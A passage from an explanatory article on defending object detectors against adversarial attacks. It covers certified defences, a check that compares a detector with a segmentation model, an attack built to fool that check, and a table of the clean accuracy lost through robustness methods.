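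Running time is the other obstacle. At YOLO26's speed on an Nvidia T4, 121 runs in a row would take 0.2 to 1.4 seconds, depending on model size. Xiang and colleagues cut the delay to 40 milliseconds on VOC with eight graphics cards and other optimisations. They suggest using the defence on recorded video or on only some frames, which would suit archived security footage better than a car's cameras.

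Newer certificates for detectors are narrower. Lébé and colleagues describe two from 2025. One bounds the worst-case IoU of single-object detectors, and the other certifies a modified YOLOv2 that detects runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels. They think neither approach can yet handle large detectors or datasets.

### Comparing the outputs of two models

A product can also try to notice an attack without resisting it. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run an object detector alongside an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. They count how many objects the two models agree on, in both label and location, and compute

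C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match and C_seg is the share of the other model's. A low C suggests an attack.

On 1,000 driving images, an attack on one of the models usually made the two clearly disagree. For the best pairs, the area under the curve (AUC) was 99.9 percent, meaning that an attacked image almost always scored lower than a clean one. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar backbones. In these pairs, an attack on one model also disrupted the other, but in a different way, so their errors didn't match.

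Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the check and tries to fool both models while making their errors agree. For one pair of models, C averaged 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 under an attack on the detector alone and 0.52 under the adapted attack. AUC fell to 95 percent, while mAP was still 1.2 for the detector and 2.7 for the segmentation model. They acknowledge that a better attack may exist. Their attack compares the models' raw proposals, whereas the check compares the finished objects.

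An attack that hides one object might worry a carmaker more than one that ruins most of the picture. Suppose the segmentation model correctly finds the five real objects in the example frame, and the detector finds those five and the false "person" on the postbox. Then C is 0.91. If an attack makes only the detector miss the stop sign, each model reports five objects, four of them match, and C is 0.80. Chen and colleagues consider even a threshold of 0.75 high enough to cause false alarms, so the check would not flag this attack. They do report catching a patch that made a model miss traffic signs, but their main tests used attacks that ruin most of the picture, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, and the check worked less well when the changes were smaller.

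False alarms add up quickly on video. The two models together ran at 20 frames per second, so an error rate of 0.1 percent would produce more than one false alarm a minute.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Classifiers also lose accuracy when developers make them robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. For pairs with the same or a closely related design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation budget, it was 8.5 points.

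Accuracy and mAP measure different things, so subtracting a loss in one from a loss in the other would be meaningless. A rough alternative is to compare the share of its original score that each model lost. RobustDet, in the table, is a defence that replaces the detector's convolution layers with ones that adapt to the image. Chen and colleagues applied it to Faster R-CNN.

| Model and data | Ordinary score | Score with defence | Share lost |
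|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ImageNet classifiers, average | 81.6 | 73.1 | 10% |
| SSD with adversarial training, VOC | 78.7 | 64.1 | 19% |
| LipSSD, VOC | 78.7 | 56.6 | 28% |
| LipSSD, KITTI | 79.8 | 76.8 | 4% |
| RobustDet, driving images | 30.2 | 19.8 | 34% |
| PBCAT, people only | 96.2 | 95.4 | 1% |
| Median smoothing, COCO | 48.7 | 31.9 | 34% |
| ObjectSeeker with YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 1% |

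Detectors seem to lose more clean accuracy than classifiers on broad benchmarks, but the losses vary widely and the attack budgets differ. Task difficulty may matter as much as model type. LipSSD lost 28 percent on VOC, which has 20 classes, and only 4 percent on KITTI, which has three. Classifiers likewise lost more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. PBCAT's loss looks tiny partly because it was tested only on detecting people. Li and colleagues give no clean score across all 80 COCO classes, so the loss for a general-purpose detector is unknown.

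RobustDet's developers might dispute the 34 percent loss, since Chen and colleagues trained that model themselves and say better settings could raise its clean score. The loss was about the same for small objects (35 percent) as for large ones (33 percent), but small objects already had a low mAP, which fell from 12.4 to 8.1. A car using this detector would therefore miss even more of the distant signs when no attacker is present.
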